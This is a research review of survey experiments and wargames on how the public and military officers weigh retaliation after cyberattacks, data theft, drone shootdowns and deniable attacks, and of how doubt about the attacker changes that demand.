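Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans could not yet imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, because cyberattacks had so far disrupted websites, payments and elections without directly killing anyone. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation, for example by telling some respondents about a real cyberattack that endangered lives before asking for their views. Allison and colleagues mention two such attacks. One cut power to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine in freezing weather in 2015, and the other was a 2020 ransomware attack on a German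 hospital network, which they give as an example of how indirect casualties can occur. If lack of precedent explains the means effect, the effect should shrink as such cases accumulate, and Kreps and Schneider's estimate, which is from before 2018, may already be too high.

The railway experiment offers an indirect check, since its staged news report made a deadly cyberattack easy to picture. Support for strikes was still slightly lower after the cyberattack than after the conventional derailment, although the gap could be due to chance. Shandler and colleagues considered whether an unfamiliar kind of attack might provoke a stronger reaction, and whether the lack of past deaths might weaken it.

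The evidence is mostly against a second explanation, that cyberattacks are less frightening. Bombs are visible, while the deaths from a failed power grid or water supply might come days after the hack, but the pooled analysis of 18 experiments found almost equal distress after the two kinds of attack. Anger was somewhat lower after the cyberattacks in the railway experiment. By the same rough calculation as for deaths, the difference accounts for at most a sixth of the effect of the means of attack in the lethal pair and a quarter in the non-lethal pair.

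Another explanation is that people see hacking as ordinary crime. That makes sense for stolen credit card money, but it is hard to see how it could explain a milder response to an attack that killed thousands. If it were the main reason, then in the railway experiment the effect of the means used should have been much larger for the theft than for the derailment, but it was nearly the same for both.

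Doubt about who carried out the attack is the explanation with the best experimental support. Kreps and Schneider point out that identifying a hacker will never be as easy as identifying whoever launched an air strike. Respondents may therefore assume some doubt that the scenario doesn't mention. Hedgecock and Sukin varied the certainty and timing of attribution separately from the means of attack, and found that an attack's covertness affected support for retaliation more than anything else they tested. Part of the 13-point gap could come from doubt that respondents assumed, and that part would disappear if they were sure who did it.

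Finally, some people may hold back out of self-interest. Marks reports that respondents often feared that the United States, which depends more on the internet than its adversaries do, would lose more in a long cyberwar. That fear would make people wary of replying with a cyberattack, but it doesn't obviously explain why they are less willing to use air strikes.

### How much the means matter compared with other things

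Two experiments compared the demand for retaliation after cyber and conventional attacks with the same outcomes. Both found less demand after the cyberattack, so the means of attack probably matters, but its effect is fairly small. In Kreps and Das's experiment, deaths added 32 points to support for air strikes, more than twice the 13 points that Kreps and Schneider found for the means of attack. This comparison is rough because the surveys were separate and used different scenarios. In the railway experiment, where only seven people died, deaths and the means of attack mattered about equally.

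Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Kreps and Das's finding that consequences matter a great deal, at least for air strikes. Hedgecock and Sukin's results also count against the simple view that judgments depend on the means of attack, because cyberattacks are usually covert but kinetic attacks, such as arson, can be too, and a government can publicly claim a cyberattack.

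### Malware and arson

Suppose malware shuts off the cooling in a data center and ruins a hall of servers in one case, and an arsonist ruins the same servers in another. Nobody is hurt in either, and the repair bill and months of lost work are the same. If the public judges cyberattacks more leniently than physical attacks with the same effects, it will want a harsher response to the arson, so anyone predicting the reaction has to classify the attack by method as well as by damage.

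The size of the difference would depend on which explanation is right. If people are more lenient toward cyberattacks because the attacks are hard to picture, footage of the burned-out hall could lead people to judge the malware attack much like the arson. If the reason is doubt about the attacker, the difference should disappear once people are confident who was responsible, and it might reverse if the arsonist is never found. If people react to the word "cyberattack" itself, the difference could persist even when they know exactly what happened.

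The available numbers come from attacks unlike either of these. The 13-point gap is for attacks that killed thousands of people, and the two non-lethal attacks in the railway experiment involved only theft. Kreps and Schneider's scenarios with heavy financial costs are closer, but their Good Authority article gives percentages only for the lethal attacks.

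## Attacks that destroy money, data or machines but kill no one

Researchers have mostly studied the loss of money, data and machines separately, although a single attack, such as a fire in a server hall, could destroy all three. Leal and Musgrave asked Americans about cyberattacks that did billions of dollars in damage. Two groups of pollsters asked how the United States should respond after Russian hackers copied government files. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg told teams of military personnel that a hostile state had shot down an American drone. People reacted so differently to these attacks that an average for "non-lethal attacks" would poorly describe the reaction to any of them.

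### Money

Leal and Musgrave's conjoint experiment varied the economic damage and casualties caused by a hypothetical cyberattack, along with the attacker, motive and target. Respondents wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and the harshest after attacks that killed people, especially many people. But they chose the same retaliation for billions of dollars in economic damage as for several deaths, according to Inkstick Media's *Ladder theory* (2022), a summary of the study that The World republished. This is the most direct evidence that a purely financial loss can create as much demand for retaliation as a deadly attack, because the experiment measured responses to both in the same way.

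Respondents wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals and civilian hackers. The attacker's motive and the type of target, whether a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less. So the public may not be much more forgiving when the victim is a private company.

Support for harsher responses rises in a curve, not a straight line, as an attack seems more severe. An extra billion dollars of damage might add a lot of support when an attack has already cost one billion and almost none when it has cost fifty billion, or the reverse. This makes it risky to estimate demand for retaliation after a very expensive attack by scaling up from a cheap one.

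Two attacks can also draw similar retaliation on average but different levels of support for military force. Leal and Musgrave's respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. In Kreps and Das's experiment, deaths raised support for air strikes but didn't change support for sanctions or a cyber reply. If most people choose a cyber reply both after billions in damage and after several deaths, the average response to the two attacks will look about the same, even if a minority would support bombing the attacker after the deaths but not after the damage.

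### The exchange rate between dollars and deaths

Leal and Musgrave's result implies that respondents treated one death as equivalent to a loss of about $220 million to $3 billion, if "billions" means $2 billion to $9 billion and "several" means three to nine people. When US agencies weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save, they value each life at roughly $10 million. Respondents therefore weighed each death at least 20 times as heavily as the agencies do. The two figures are compatible because the agencies are valuing small changes in the risk of an accident, while respondents were thinking about people whom an attacker had killed.

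Two experiments from earlier sections give looser estimates. In both, the deadly attack created more demand for military strikes than the theft did. If demand rises in proportion to the loss, each death must count for more than the amount stolen divided by the number of deaths.

| Experiment | Money lost | Deaths | Stronger demand after | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (Shandler and colleagues) | Tens of millions stolen | 7 | Deaths, by a little | More than about $3–13 million |
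| Kreps and Das | $3 billion or $30 billion stolen | Hundreds or thousands | Deaths, by a lot | More than about $3–15 million |
| Leal and Musgrave | Billions in damage | Several | Neither | About $220 million to $3 billion |

The three rows are compatible, because the first two give only a minimum. But demand probably doesn't rise in proportion to the loss. Kreps and Das made the thefts and death tolls about ten times larger in some versions, and support for air strikes rose by less than four points. They concluded that people seemed unable to distinguish between attacks that differed only by orders of magnitude. If so, people may see both "billions of dollars" and "several deaths" simply as very serious, and the amount of money that creates as much demand as one death would be different at every scale. The rows therefore don't show that a loss of $500 billion creates as much demand as 500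 deaths.

The theft that Kreps and Das described may also be a weak example of a financial attack. In the smaller version, hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion in savings, so the average victim lost at least $3 million. Respondents who noticed this would have understood that the victims were rich. More people might be angry if millions of ordinary savers lost the same sum, or if the loss came from the shutdown of a port or a payment system. A bank or an insurer might also repay stolen savings, which makes the theft different from the economic damage that Leal and Musgrave described.

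This could help explain why losses of billions of dollars raised support for retaliation far less than deaths did in Kreps and Das's experiment, but as much as deaths did in Leal and Musgrave's. The death tolls are a more obvious reason, since hundreds or thousands of people died in Kreps and Das's scenarios and only several in Leal and Musgrave's comparison.

### Data

In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence planted malicious code in a software update from SolarWinds, a company whose customers included US government agencies and large firms. They used it to steal information from the Pentagon, the Treasury, intelligence agencies, nuclear laboratories and Fortune 500 companies. The operation ran from at least March until its discovery in December. It killed nobody and, as far as the public knew, destroyed nothing.

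Soon after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, Sukin, Hedgecock and Leah Matchett polled 2,500 Americans and published the results in The National Interest as *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. They asked which response people would "most prefer", so each respondent picked one. A few weeks later, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,021 adults for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a US research organization, and let them support several responses at once. The Chicago Council's *SolarWinds Breach* gives the national totals from this poll, and Smeltz and Helm analyze it in *SolarWinds Hack*.

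| Response to SolarWinds | Most preferred (Sukin and Hedgecock) | Supported (Chicago Council) |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 6% | – |
| Public denunciation of Russia | 9% | – |
| Sanctions | 42% | 75% |
| Cyber or physical attack | 42% | – |
| Cyberattack on Russian government computers | – | 44% |
| Cyberattack on Russian civilian infrastructure | – | 23% |
| Air strikes on Russian military targets | – | 10% |

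The apparent level of demand depends a lot on the form of the question. Sanctions got 42% in one poll and 75% in the other, probably mostly because the first poll asked people to choose a favorite, so anyone who wanted both sanctions and a cyberattack had to leave one out. Only the 75% figure measures how many people would support sanctions.

Sukin and her co-authors stress that most people did not want offensive retaliation. However, only 6% wanted no response at all, and nearly half the public supported hacking the Russian government over an operation that many scholars regard as ordinary espionage. Few people supported bombing. Chicago Council respondents who had followed the story most closely were more willing than others to attack Russian government computers (60%) and civilian infrastructure (33%), but hardly more willing to support air strikes (13%).

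The first poll's published figures are also inconsistent. Among men, 25% preferred a physical attack and 34% a cyberattack, so 59% favored offensive retaliation. Among women, the shares were 13% and 27%, or 40% in all. For the national figure to be 42%, about nine in ten respondents would have to be women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be about 50%. The true level was probably between 42% and 50%, so it is unclear from the poll whether the majority opposed to offensive retaliation was large or very slim.

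#### Stealing data in person

Sukin and her co-authors compare SolarWinds with a hypothetical Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" on the United States that led to the theft of large amounts of personal information. More than two thirds of Americans preferred offensive retaliation for the hypothetical attack, at least 25 points more than for SolarWinds (or about 17, if the figures by sex are the correct ones).

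The means of attack seems to have a large effect on support for retaliation when nobody dies, but these cases also differ in other ways. SolarWinds was a real event that a sitting president was playing down, and the hackers were mainly after government and corporate secrets. The other attack was hypothetical and exposed personal data. *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats*, from the Chicago Council, reports a 2017 survey in which 34% of Americans were concerned about theft of personal information, 22% about theft of classified government information and 43% about damage to infrastructure. People may therefore have cared less about what the SolarWinds hackers took. The words "physical, in-person attack" may also have made some respondents imagine violence.

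About two thirds of Americans wanted an offensive response even though the attack was described as one that only took information and killed no one. "Offensive" includes a cyberattack in return, so the result doesn't show that two thirds would support bombing.

In both cases, the attackers copied data and left the original in place. If an attacker instead erased years of medical records or corrupted a company's only copy of a design, the victim would lose the use of the data as well as its secrecy. That would be sabotage in the sense used here, whereas SolarWinds was espionage. The closest evidence concerns the exposure of data, not its destruction. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer found that people were more likely to call an attack cyberterrorism when the attackers published stolen data.

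### Machines

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports the closest existing test of how people respond when an attacker physically destroys a machine and kills nobody. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience for games at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in the fall of 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations center and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander.

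In the scenario, Katunia, an invented country hostile to the United States, is in a border dispute with Dakastan, an invented US ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on the Katunian side of the border. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for all seven teams.

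Note-takers recorded the discussions, and Lin-Greenberg looked in the notes for what each team planned and why.

| Number of teams that... | Drone (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft, four dead (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces for the remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's military capability | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
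| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven teams is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical proof, but the split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35.

#### What the drone teams did instead

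All four drone teams responded to the attack. One asked diplomats to condemn it and moved later flights further from the border. Another wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations and threatened sanctions unless it withdrew its anti-aircraft systems. That team also gave future drones a fighter escort and threatened military retaliation for any further attack. A third team protested formally, raised its alert level and ordered another reconnaissance flight. The last sent aircraft near the disputed area as a show of force.

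The players' reasons were mostly practical. They saw the Predator as "a mostly disposable asset" and made jokes, such as sending Katunia a bill. They thought an air strike might kill Katunians and start a war, but they feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on aircraft with people in them. One player said, "Yes, they destroyed only material, but we need to deter future activity." A show of force appealed to them because it would demonstrate what the United States could do without attacking Katunia.

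Concern about looking weak was about as common among the drone teams as among the others, although Lin-Greenberg had expected drone teams to discuss reputation little. A loss without casualties removed most of the anger and the wish to weaken the enemy, but not the worry that an unanswered attack would encourage another.

#### What deaths added

Teams that had lost a crew took a different tone. An Army colonel remarked that "the gloves are off." Players rejected an embargo, sanctions and cyber operations as too weak a response to the deaths of American service members. Two teams also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. They considered this a duty, even though it would break international law and risk more fighting.

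Even after four deaths, these players wanted a strike in proportion to the attack, and some looked for one that would kill nobody. One team chose to hit hangars because few people would be in them. Another debated whether to wait, destroy a single missile site or attack a whole company of them, and chose the single site. A cyber operations officer on that team wanted to move forces into position first and use them only if Katunia didn't change its behavior, but his teammates overruled him.

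The crewed aircraft also costs more, at about $17 million compared with just over $4 million for the Predator. The price difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the teams that lost the crewed aircraft never mentioned its price.

#### When the pilot survives

Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey experiment on 158 US military officers. Each read a similar scenario in which the enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot died, was captured or came home safely. The officers then chose one of five responses: no action, a formal diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site.

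On average, the officers chose milder responses for the drone than for a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot had survived. Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers don't respond only to deaths, and that they see drones and crewed aircraft as fundamentally different.

One likely reason is that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, whether or not the crew survives. If so, an attack that nearly kills someone may draw more retaliation than an attack on a target everyone knows to be empty. A bomb in an occupied building is an attack of the first kind, even if all the staff escape by luck. Capturing a pilot adds a further problem, because the victim's government then has a citizen to get back. After the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960, a planned summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. In MIT News' *How drones are altering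 contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, though nobody can test that.

#### From officers to the public

The players and the 158 officers were planning a military response, so their choices are only indirect evidence about public demand. For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg also ran shootdown experiments on members of the public. He concluded that his surveys, wargames and historical cases together strongly support the theory. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he has since argued that losing a drone doesn't create the same domestic pressure for retaliation as losing service members.

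Leaders who expect little retaliation may attack more often. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. He thinks that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially if they make it harder for a state to operate. Low public demand for retaliation after one attack may therefore not last if the attacks continue.

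### Which losses come closest to deaths

Among attacks that kill no one, those that cause very large economic damage come closest to deadly attacks in the demand for retaliation they create. Leal and Musgrave's respondents treated billions of dollars in damage like several deaths. Every one of Lin-Greenberg's teams, by contrast, responded much more mildly to a destroyed drone than to four deaths. The SolarWinds polls did not include a deadly attack for comparison, but only one in ten Americans favored air strikes, so the theft of government data probably creates far less demand for military force than deaths do.

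The drone was also worth far less than the billions of dollars in economic damage. At Leal and Musgrave's exchange rate, four deaths are worth at least $900 million, while a Predator costs about $4 million. Even the $130 million drone that Iran shot down in 2019 would count for less than one death. The drone teams' restraint is what this exchange rate would predict. It shows how military planners react to losing a fairly cheap machine, which their side sends into danger partly because it can afford to lose it, but not that people would care little about the loss of any machine. A data center can cost billions, so the result for economic damage may be the better guide to how people would react to losing one.

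The MC-12 teams ignored the price of their aircraft, and players on the drone teams often joked that nobody had been on board. If people first ask whether anyone was hurt and consider the cost only afterwards, even the loss of a machine worth billions might draw a response closer to that of the drone teams than to the response to a deadly attack. Leal and Musgrave's finding counts against this, but they studied cyberattacks, where economic damage need not involve a destroyed machine. Nobody has asked people to compare the physical destruction of something very expensive with a small number of deaths.

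How attacks rank in public demand for retaliation also depends on the type of response. About three quarters of Americans wanted sanctions after a theft of government data, and in Kreps and Das's experiment support for sanctions was just as high without deaths as with them. Support for sanctions or cyber retaliation can be nearly as high after an attack that kills no one as after a deadly one, and the difference is large only for military force.

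### What the experiments left out

The Predator was an ordinary aircraft, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire its old drones. An officer on one of the drone teams said that for an "extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike, which suggests that a machine's strategic value matters as well as its price. None of the teams received a scenario with such an aircraft. Leal and Musgrave varied the target, but this does not test the importance of the equipment, since a hospital or a military base can own both trivial and vital equipment.

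Victims could recover from most of these losses fairly easily. A bank can refund stolen savings, the government still had its files after SolarWinds, and the Air Force had other Predators. Losing a transformer that takes two years to replace might cost less than the stolen savings but do more harm to the people who depend on it. Researchers can't tell whether the public cares about that difference if their surveys describe damage only in dollars.

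Katunia attacked an aircraft abroad, over an ally's territory. Lin-Greenberg notes that severe attacks, such as those on a country's homeland, may provoke hatred as well as anger. If so, officers who would not go to war over a Predator in Dakastan might react differently to the destruction of a power station in Ohio.

In 2019, Lin-Greenberg suggested a wargame that could fill some of these gaps. Every team would lose the same power plant, but some would learn that soldiers without insignia disabled it, others that a Russian air strike did, and the rest that a suspected Russian cyberattack did. This design would measure how the means of attack affects demand for retaliation when a machine is destroyed on home or allied soil. Varying the length of the blackout would also test whether a year-long loss creates more demand than a one-day loss.

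## How doubt about the attacker changes the demand

Most cyberattacks kill no one, and their victims often can't be sure who carried them out. Either fact could explain weak public demand for retaliation. Physical sabotage raises the same problem. *War Without End*, a study from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Russian-linked sabotage across Europe that perpetrators rarely claim and victims often attribute ambiguously, and that almost never leads to decisive retaliation. The record would look the same whether Europeans held back because each attack seemed tolerable or because they couldn't prove who was behind it.

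The two reasons can be written as two parts of one difference. Suppose someone compares a deadly attack by a known enemy with a casualty-free attack by an unknown one. With D again standing for average demand,

D(deaths, known) − D(no deaths, unknown) = [D(deaths, known) − D(no deaths, known)] + [D(no deaths, known) − D(no deaths, unknown)].

The gap in public demand for retaliation between a deadly attack by a known attacker and a casualty-free attack by an uncertain one has two parts. The first is the effect of lethality when everyone knows who was responsible, and the second is the demand lost to doubt about the attacker. If the lethality effect is close to zero, proof of who was responsible would make people respond to a casualty-free attack as they do to a deadly one. If it is large, proof would raise demand but leave a gap.

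### The case that doubt matters most

Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment in *Responding to Uncertainty* bears most directly on this because it varied the damage, the means of attack, and the certainty and timing of attribution. Covertness mattered most and scale did not. Physical attacks as covert as a typical cyberattack also drew less support for retaliation, so the use of computers can't be the whole explanation. Taken at face value, these results mean that the first bracket is small and doubt accounts for most of the difference.

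However, a ranking like this depends on how much the researchers varied each feature. Going from vague suspicion to near-proof is a big step, perhaps bigger than going from one serious level of damage to another. According to *Denying the Obvious*, a 2024 article in the journal International Organization, respondents in Hedgecock and Sukin's scenario also had only a terse statement from their own government, and the accused government did not reply. With so little other information, people had to rely heavily on the stated certainty.

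Kreps and Das found nearly the opposite for air strikes, where deaths mattered a great deal and certainty hardly at all. One explanation is that their suspect was Russia, which many Americans would have believed guilty anyway.

### How certain people need to be

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, provide evidence for that explanation from their conjoint experiment on suspected attackers such as China and Britain. They propose that people need a certain level of confidence in the attribution before they will support an economic, diplomatic or military response. Support fell as certainty fell, by an amount that depended on the suspect and the respondent's party. Doubt reduced support more when the suspect was an ally, since people were readier to give the benefit of the doubt to a friendly country than to a rival. They conclude that people fill gaps in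 the evidence with their existing political views of the suspect.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could work and where deaths come in. (It is an illustration, not Jardine and colleagues' own model.) Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the value a person places on punishing a guilty attacker, C the harm of punishing an innocent country, and K the cost of the response itself, such as the risk of a wider war. The person supports the response if

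pB > (1 − p)C + K, which means p > (C + K) / (B + C).

Suspecting an ally raises C, so the person needs more certainty. Deaths raise B, so the person needs less. With made-up values of C = 10, B = 10 for an attack that killed no one and B = 20 for a deadly one, the certainty required is:

| Response | No deaths | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions (K = 2) | 60% | 40% |
| Air strikes (K = 12) | Never enough | 73% |

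When intelligence agencies are 50% sure who the attacker is, the person in this example wants sanctions only after the deadly attack. At 70%, they want sanctions after both attacks. Better evidence removes the difference for sanctions but creates one for air strikes, because this person doesn't think bombing is worth the risk when nobody died, however strong the proof. Kreps and Das similarly found that deaths affected support for air strikes but not for sanctions.

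Doubt may also frighten people while reducing their support for retaliation. Shandler told Georgia Tech that people imagine cyberattacks to be much worse than they are, and that the lack of information scares them. He wants governments to be more open about attacks. Going by the results of his own experiment, though, a government that published convincing evidence would also increase support for retaliation.

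### When the attacker denies it

*Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments on whether a country's denial lowers demand for retaliation even when the evidence clearly points to that country. Respondents read that ships had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. In one version the attacker's foreign minister claimed responsibility, and in the other he denied any involvement. The scenario didn't mention deaths, so it is closer to a physical attack on property alone than most of the experiments so far.

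The researchers asked how strongly people favored public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes on a military base, and a declaration of war followed by invasion, then combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The averages below are calculated from the overall means and regression results in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*.

| Suspect and evidence | Respondents | Attacker admits it | Attacker denies it | Effect of denial |
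|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, observers say the ships looked Iranian | 954 | 62.4 | 47.7 | −14.7 |
| Qatar, observers say the ships looked Qatari | 477 | 63.8 | 41.9 | −21.9 |
| Iran, with satellite images, eyewitnesses and intelligence | 492 | 67.7 | 64.0 | −3.7 |

In the first experiment, a denial reduced support for air strikes by 22% and for war by 19%. It worked better for Qatar, a friendlier country, which fits Jardine and colleagues' finding about allies. Hawks and doves reacted about equally.

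In the third experiment, the denial lost most of its effect when the evidence was strong, and the remaining 3.7 points fell just short of statistical significance. Demand after a denial was 16 points higher than in the first experiment, although the damage was the same. The comparison is loose, because the researchers surveyed the two groups ten months apart and standardized each group's answers separately, but the gap is far larger than sampling error. Doubt about the attacker can therefore considerably reduce demand for retaliation after an attack on property.

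These scores include condemnation and sanctions in the average, so they don't show that most people wanted to bomb Iran. Some respondents may also have assumed that sailors drowned, since two tankers had sunk. In the third experiment, crew members from the attacked ships identified the attackers, so respondents knew at least some had survived, and demand was still higher.

#### Why a denial works

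The researchers tested three explanations for the effect of a denial: it makes people less sure who carried out the attack, it reduces the damage to the country's reputation from not responding, and it makes the attack less insulting. In the first experiment they attributed 32% of the effect to doubt, 22% to reputation and 10% to insult. The share for doubt ranged from 21% to 46% in the appendix's alternative analyses, but doubt had the largest share in all of them.

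The reputation result means that demand for retaliation depends on more than certainty about who attacked. An open admission can look like a dare, and a country that ignores a dare looks weak. A denial spares the country some of that embarrassment, even if nobody believes it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) also separate deniability from uncertainty, using an experiment with West Point cadets.

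The questionnaire printed in the appendix swaps the reminders shown before the questions on reputation, insult and certainty, so people who read a denial would see a reminder of an admission. This is probably a printing mistake, because more than 93% of respondents later remembered correctly what the attacker had said. Even if respondents did see the swapped reminders, the main result would not be in doubt, because the reminders before the questions about retaliation are correct.

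Republicans and Democrats were about equally certain of Iran's guilt, and both were more certain than people who belonged to neither party. There was no clear party difference in certainty about Qatar's guilt, though that sample was half the size.

### An experiment that found no effect

In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon report a May 2022 experiment in which a Russian denial made no significant difference to demand for retaliation. They told 854 US residents about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but couldn't rule out an accident. Russia then either claimed or denied responsibility.

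On its face, this scenario should have made a denial more effective than in the tanker experiments, because an accident was a real possibility and a claim of responsibility would have settled the matter. Several differences between the designs could explain why it wasn't:

- **The suspect.** Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier and had just made a threat, so respondents had good reason to disbelieve its denial.
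- **The risk.** Americans may be unwilling to fight a nuclear power whatever it admits. If few people support war to begin with, a denial can't lower support much. *Denying the Obvious* makes the same point, and says that its own scenarios use weaker attackers partly for this reason.
- **The responses.** Pischedda and Cheon asked only about air strikes on a Russian base in Ukraine and about war with Russian forces there. The tanker experiments also asked about condemnation and sanctions.

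The response options alone can't explain the difference in results, because in the first tanker experiment the denial reduced support for air strikes and war by the largest percentage. But in the third, where the evidence against Iran was strong, the denial had a significant effect only on support for condemnation and sanctions. It had no significant effect on support for air strikes and war, the two options closest to Pischedda and Cheon's, which matches their finding.

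The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A denial greatly lowers demand for retaliation when people are unsure who carried out the attack, but has little effect when they have made up their minds, whether because of satellite images or because the suspect is Russia. Pischedda and Cheon's sample was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one in the first tanker experiment (about 0.6 standard deviations), but had roughly a one in four chance of missing an effect the size of the one in the third (about 0.17).

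### Would proof close the gap?

The evidence suggests that certainty about the attacker wouldn't make people as willing to use military force after a casualty-free attack as after a lethal one. If doubt were the main reason people hold back after a casualty-free attack, the large difference that deaths made in Kreps and Das's experiment should have shrunk as US intelligence became more certain, but they report no sign of that. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, everyone knew that Katunia had fired the missile, yet only the teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes.

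Sanctions and other milder responses differ because they have more support to begin with. About eight in ten of Kreps and Das's respondents wanted sanctions even after the bank theft, so proof of who did it could add little. This may also explain why Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation at every scale of attack. If their measure mostly captured a general wish to respond, it would vary more with doubt about the attacker than with damage, while support for bombing would vary more with damage.

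Deaths may also affect how much proof people ask for. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) told respondents about a major terrorist attack that a fictional armed group had probably carried out but hadn't claimed. Some read that the attack hit their own country and others that it hit a different one. Given the same evidence, people whose own country was attacked were more confident about who did it, partly because they were angrier. A death toll might also make the public quicker to settle on a culprit, since the deadly cyberattack in the railway experiment made people angrier than the card theft did. This is an inference, because Pischedda and colleagues varied which country was attacked and not how many people died, and the differences in anger in the railway experiment were small.

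After a lethal attack, people may call for retaliation even when the attacker's identity is in doubt, but that doubt can keep presidents from retaliating. After the battleship USS Maine sank in 1898, killing more than 250 American sailors, "Remember the Maine" became a rallying cry for war with Spain, although Pischedda and Cheon point out that it was unclear whether Spain was responsible. After suicide bombers killed American sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, the US government suspected al-Qaeda, but neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, for lack of firm evidence.

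Proof of who carried out an attack may have less effect if it arrives late. Investigators can take months to trace a hack, and Hedgecock and Sukin found that both long discovery times and uncertain attribution reduce support for retaliation. A government would probably face less public pressure to act if it named the attacker a year later than if it did so the same day with equal certainty.

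## What officials and officers choose in wargames and surveys

After an attack, advisers draft the options, military officers plan the strikes, and a head of government chooses the response. If these people were much more or much less willing to strike back than the public, public demand would be a poor guide to what happens. Researchers can rarely watch governments make such decisions, so they have run wargames and survey experiments with officers, officials and military trainees. Few of these studies compare an attack that killed people with one that did not, and Lin-Greenberg's drone games are the main exception. The others mostly show how the means of attack, the attacker and the available weapons affect the response.

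### De-escalation in crisis games

Benjamin Jensen, a political scientist at Marine Corps University, has run cyber crisis games with several co-authors. He and David Banks described the first ones in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. More than 100 military officers and university students took part. In the game Island Intercept, they played China or the United States in a worsening dispute in the South China Sea. They could use diplomatic, economic, military or cyber measures, or de-escalate. Players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely launched offensive cyber operations. Those on the Chinese side preferred to gather intelligence, lobby diplomatically and wait.

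Jensen and Banks then turned the game into a survey of 800 people on Mechanical Turk. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor escalation by diplomatic or economic means, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations. These shares add up to 100%, so nobody chose military force, but Jensen and Banks don't say whether the survey offered it.

The 52% is weak evidence about retaliation, because respondents were managing a territorial dispute, not responding to an attack on their country. The survey tested whether people would use cyber weapons in a crisis, and most did not. The respondents were also members of the public, so the survey shows that ordinary people had similar instincts to the officers and students in the game, but not what officials would do.

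In a second game, Netwar, players acted as the government, a paramilitary group, a company or a network of hackers and activists in a conflict inside a weak and corrupt state. In the matching survey, about 43% chose to limit escalation. In another survey of 800 people, which took the type of government into account, democracies escalated to cyber measures 18% of the time and authoritarian governments 35%. The role people play can change their choices a lot, so a citizen might choose a different response after becoming a minister.

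#### Does a cyber option calm a crisis?

Jensen and Brandon Valeriano later surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two invented nuclear rivals with a territorial dispute. The scenario varied whether the crisis included a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber responses. Their report, *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), concludes that cyber operations offer an "offramp", a way for a state to harm a rival and show resolve without using military force. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) makes a similar case from an experimental wargame.

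Jensen and Valeriano also ran the Green and Purple crisis in live sessions with 400 people. More than half were students in advanced politics courses, 100 were in the military and 40 held foreign policy positions in government. Only 20 of the 400 initially wanted to escalate, while 199 wanted a proportional response and 170 wanted to de-escalate. The share who wanted to de-escalate, with 100 people in each cell, was:

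| | Cyber responses available | No cyber responses available |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival seems to have used cyber operations** | 41% | 44% |
| **No sign of rival cyber operations** | 57% | 28% |

Averaged across the columns, 42.5% of participants wanted to de-escalate both when the rival had used cyber operations and when it had not. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that a cyberattack makes people respond more mildly to a crisis.

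The argument that cyber options offer an offramp from a crisis rests on comparing the table's columns. Overall, 49% of participants wanted to de-escalate when they had cyber options and 36% when they did not. But the whole difference comes from the bottom row, where the rival did not appear to have used cyber operations. When the rival did appear to have used them, having a cyber response available made no measurable difference. If cyber options calmed crises in general, they should have done so in both rows.

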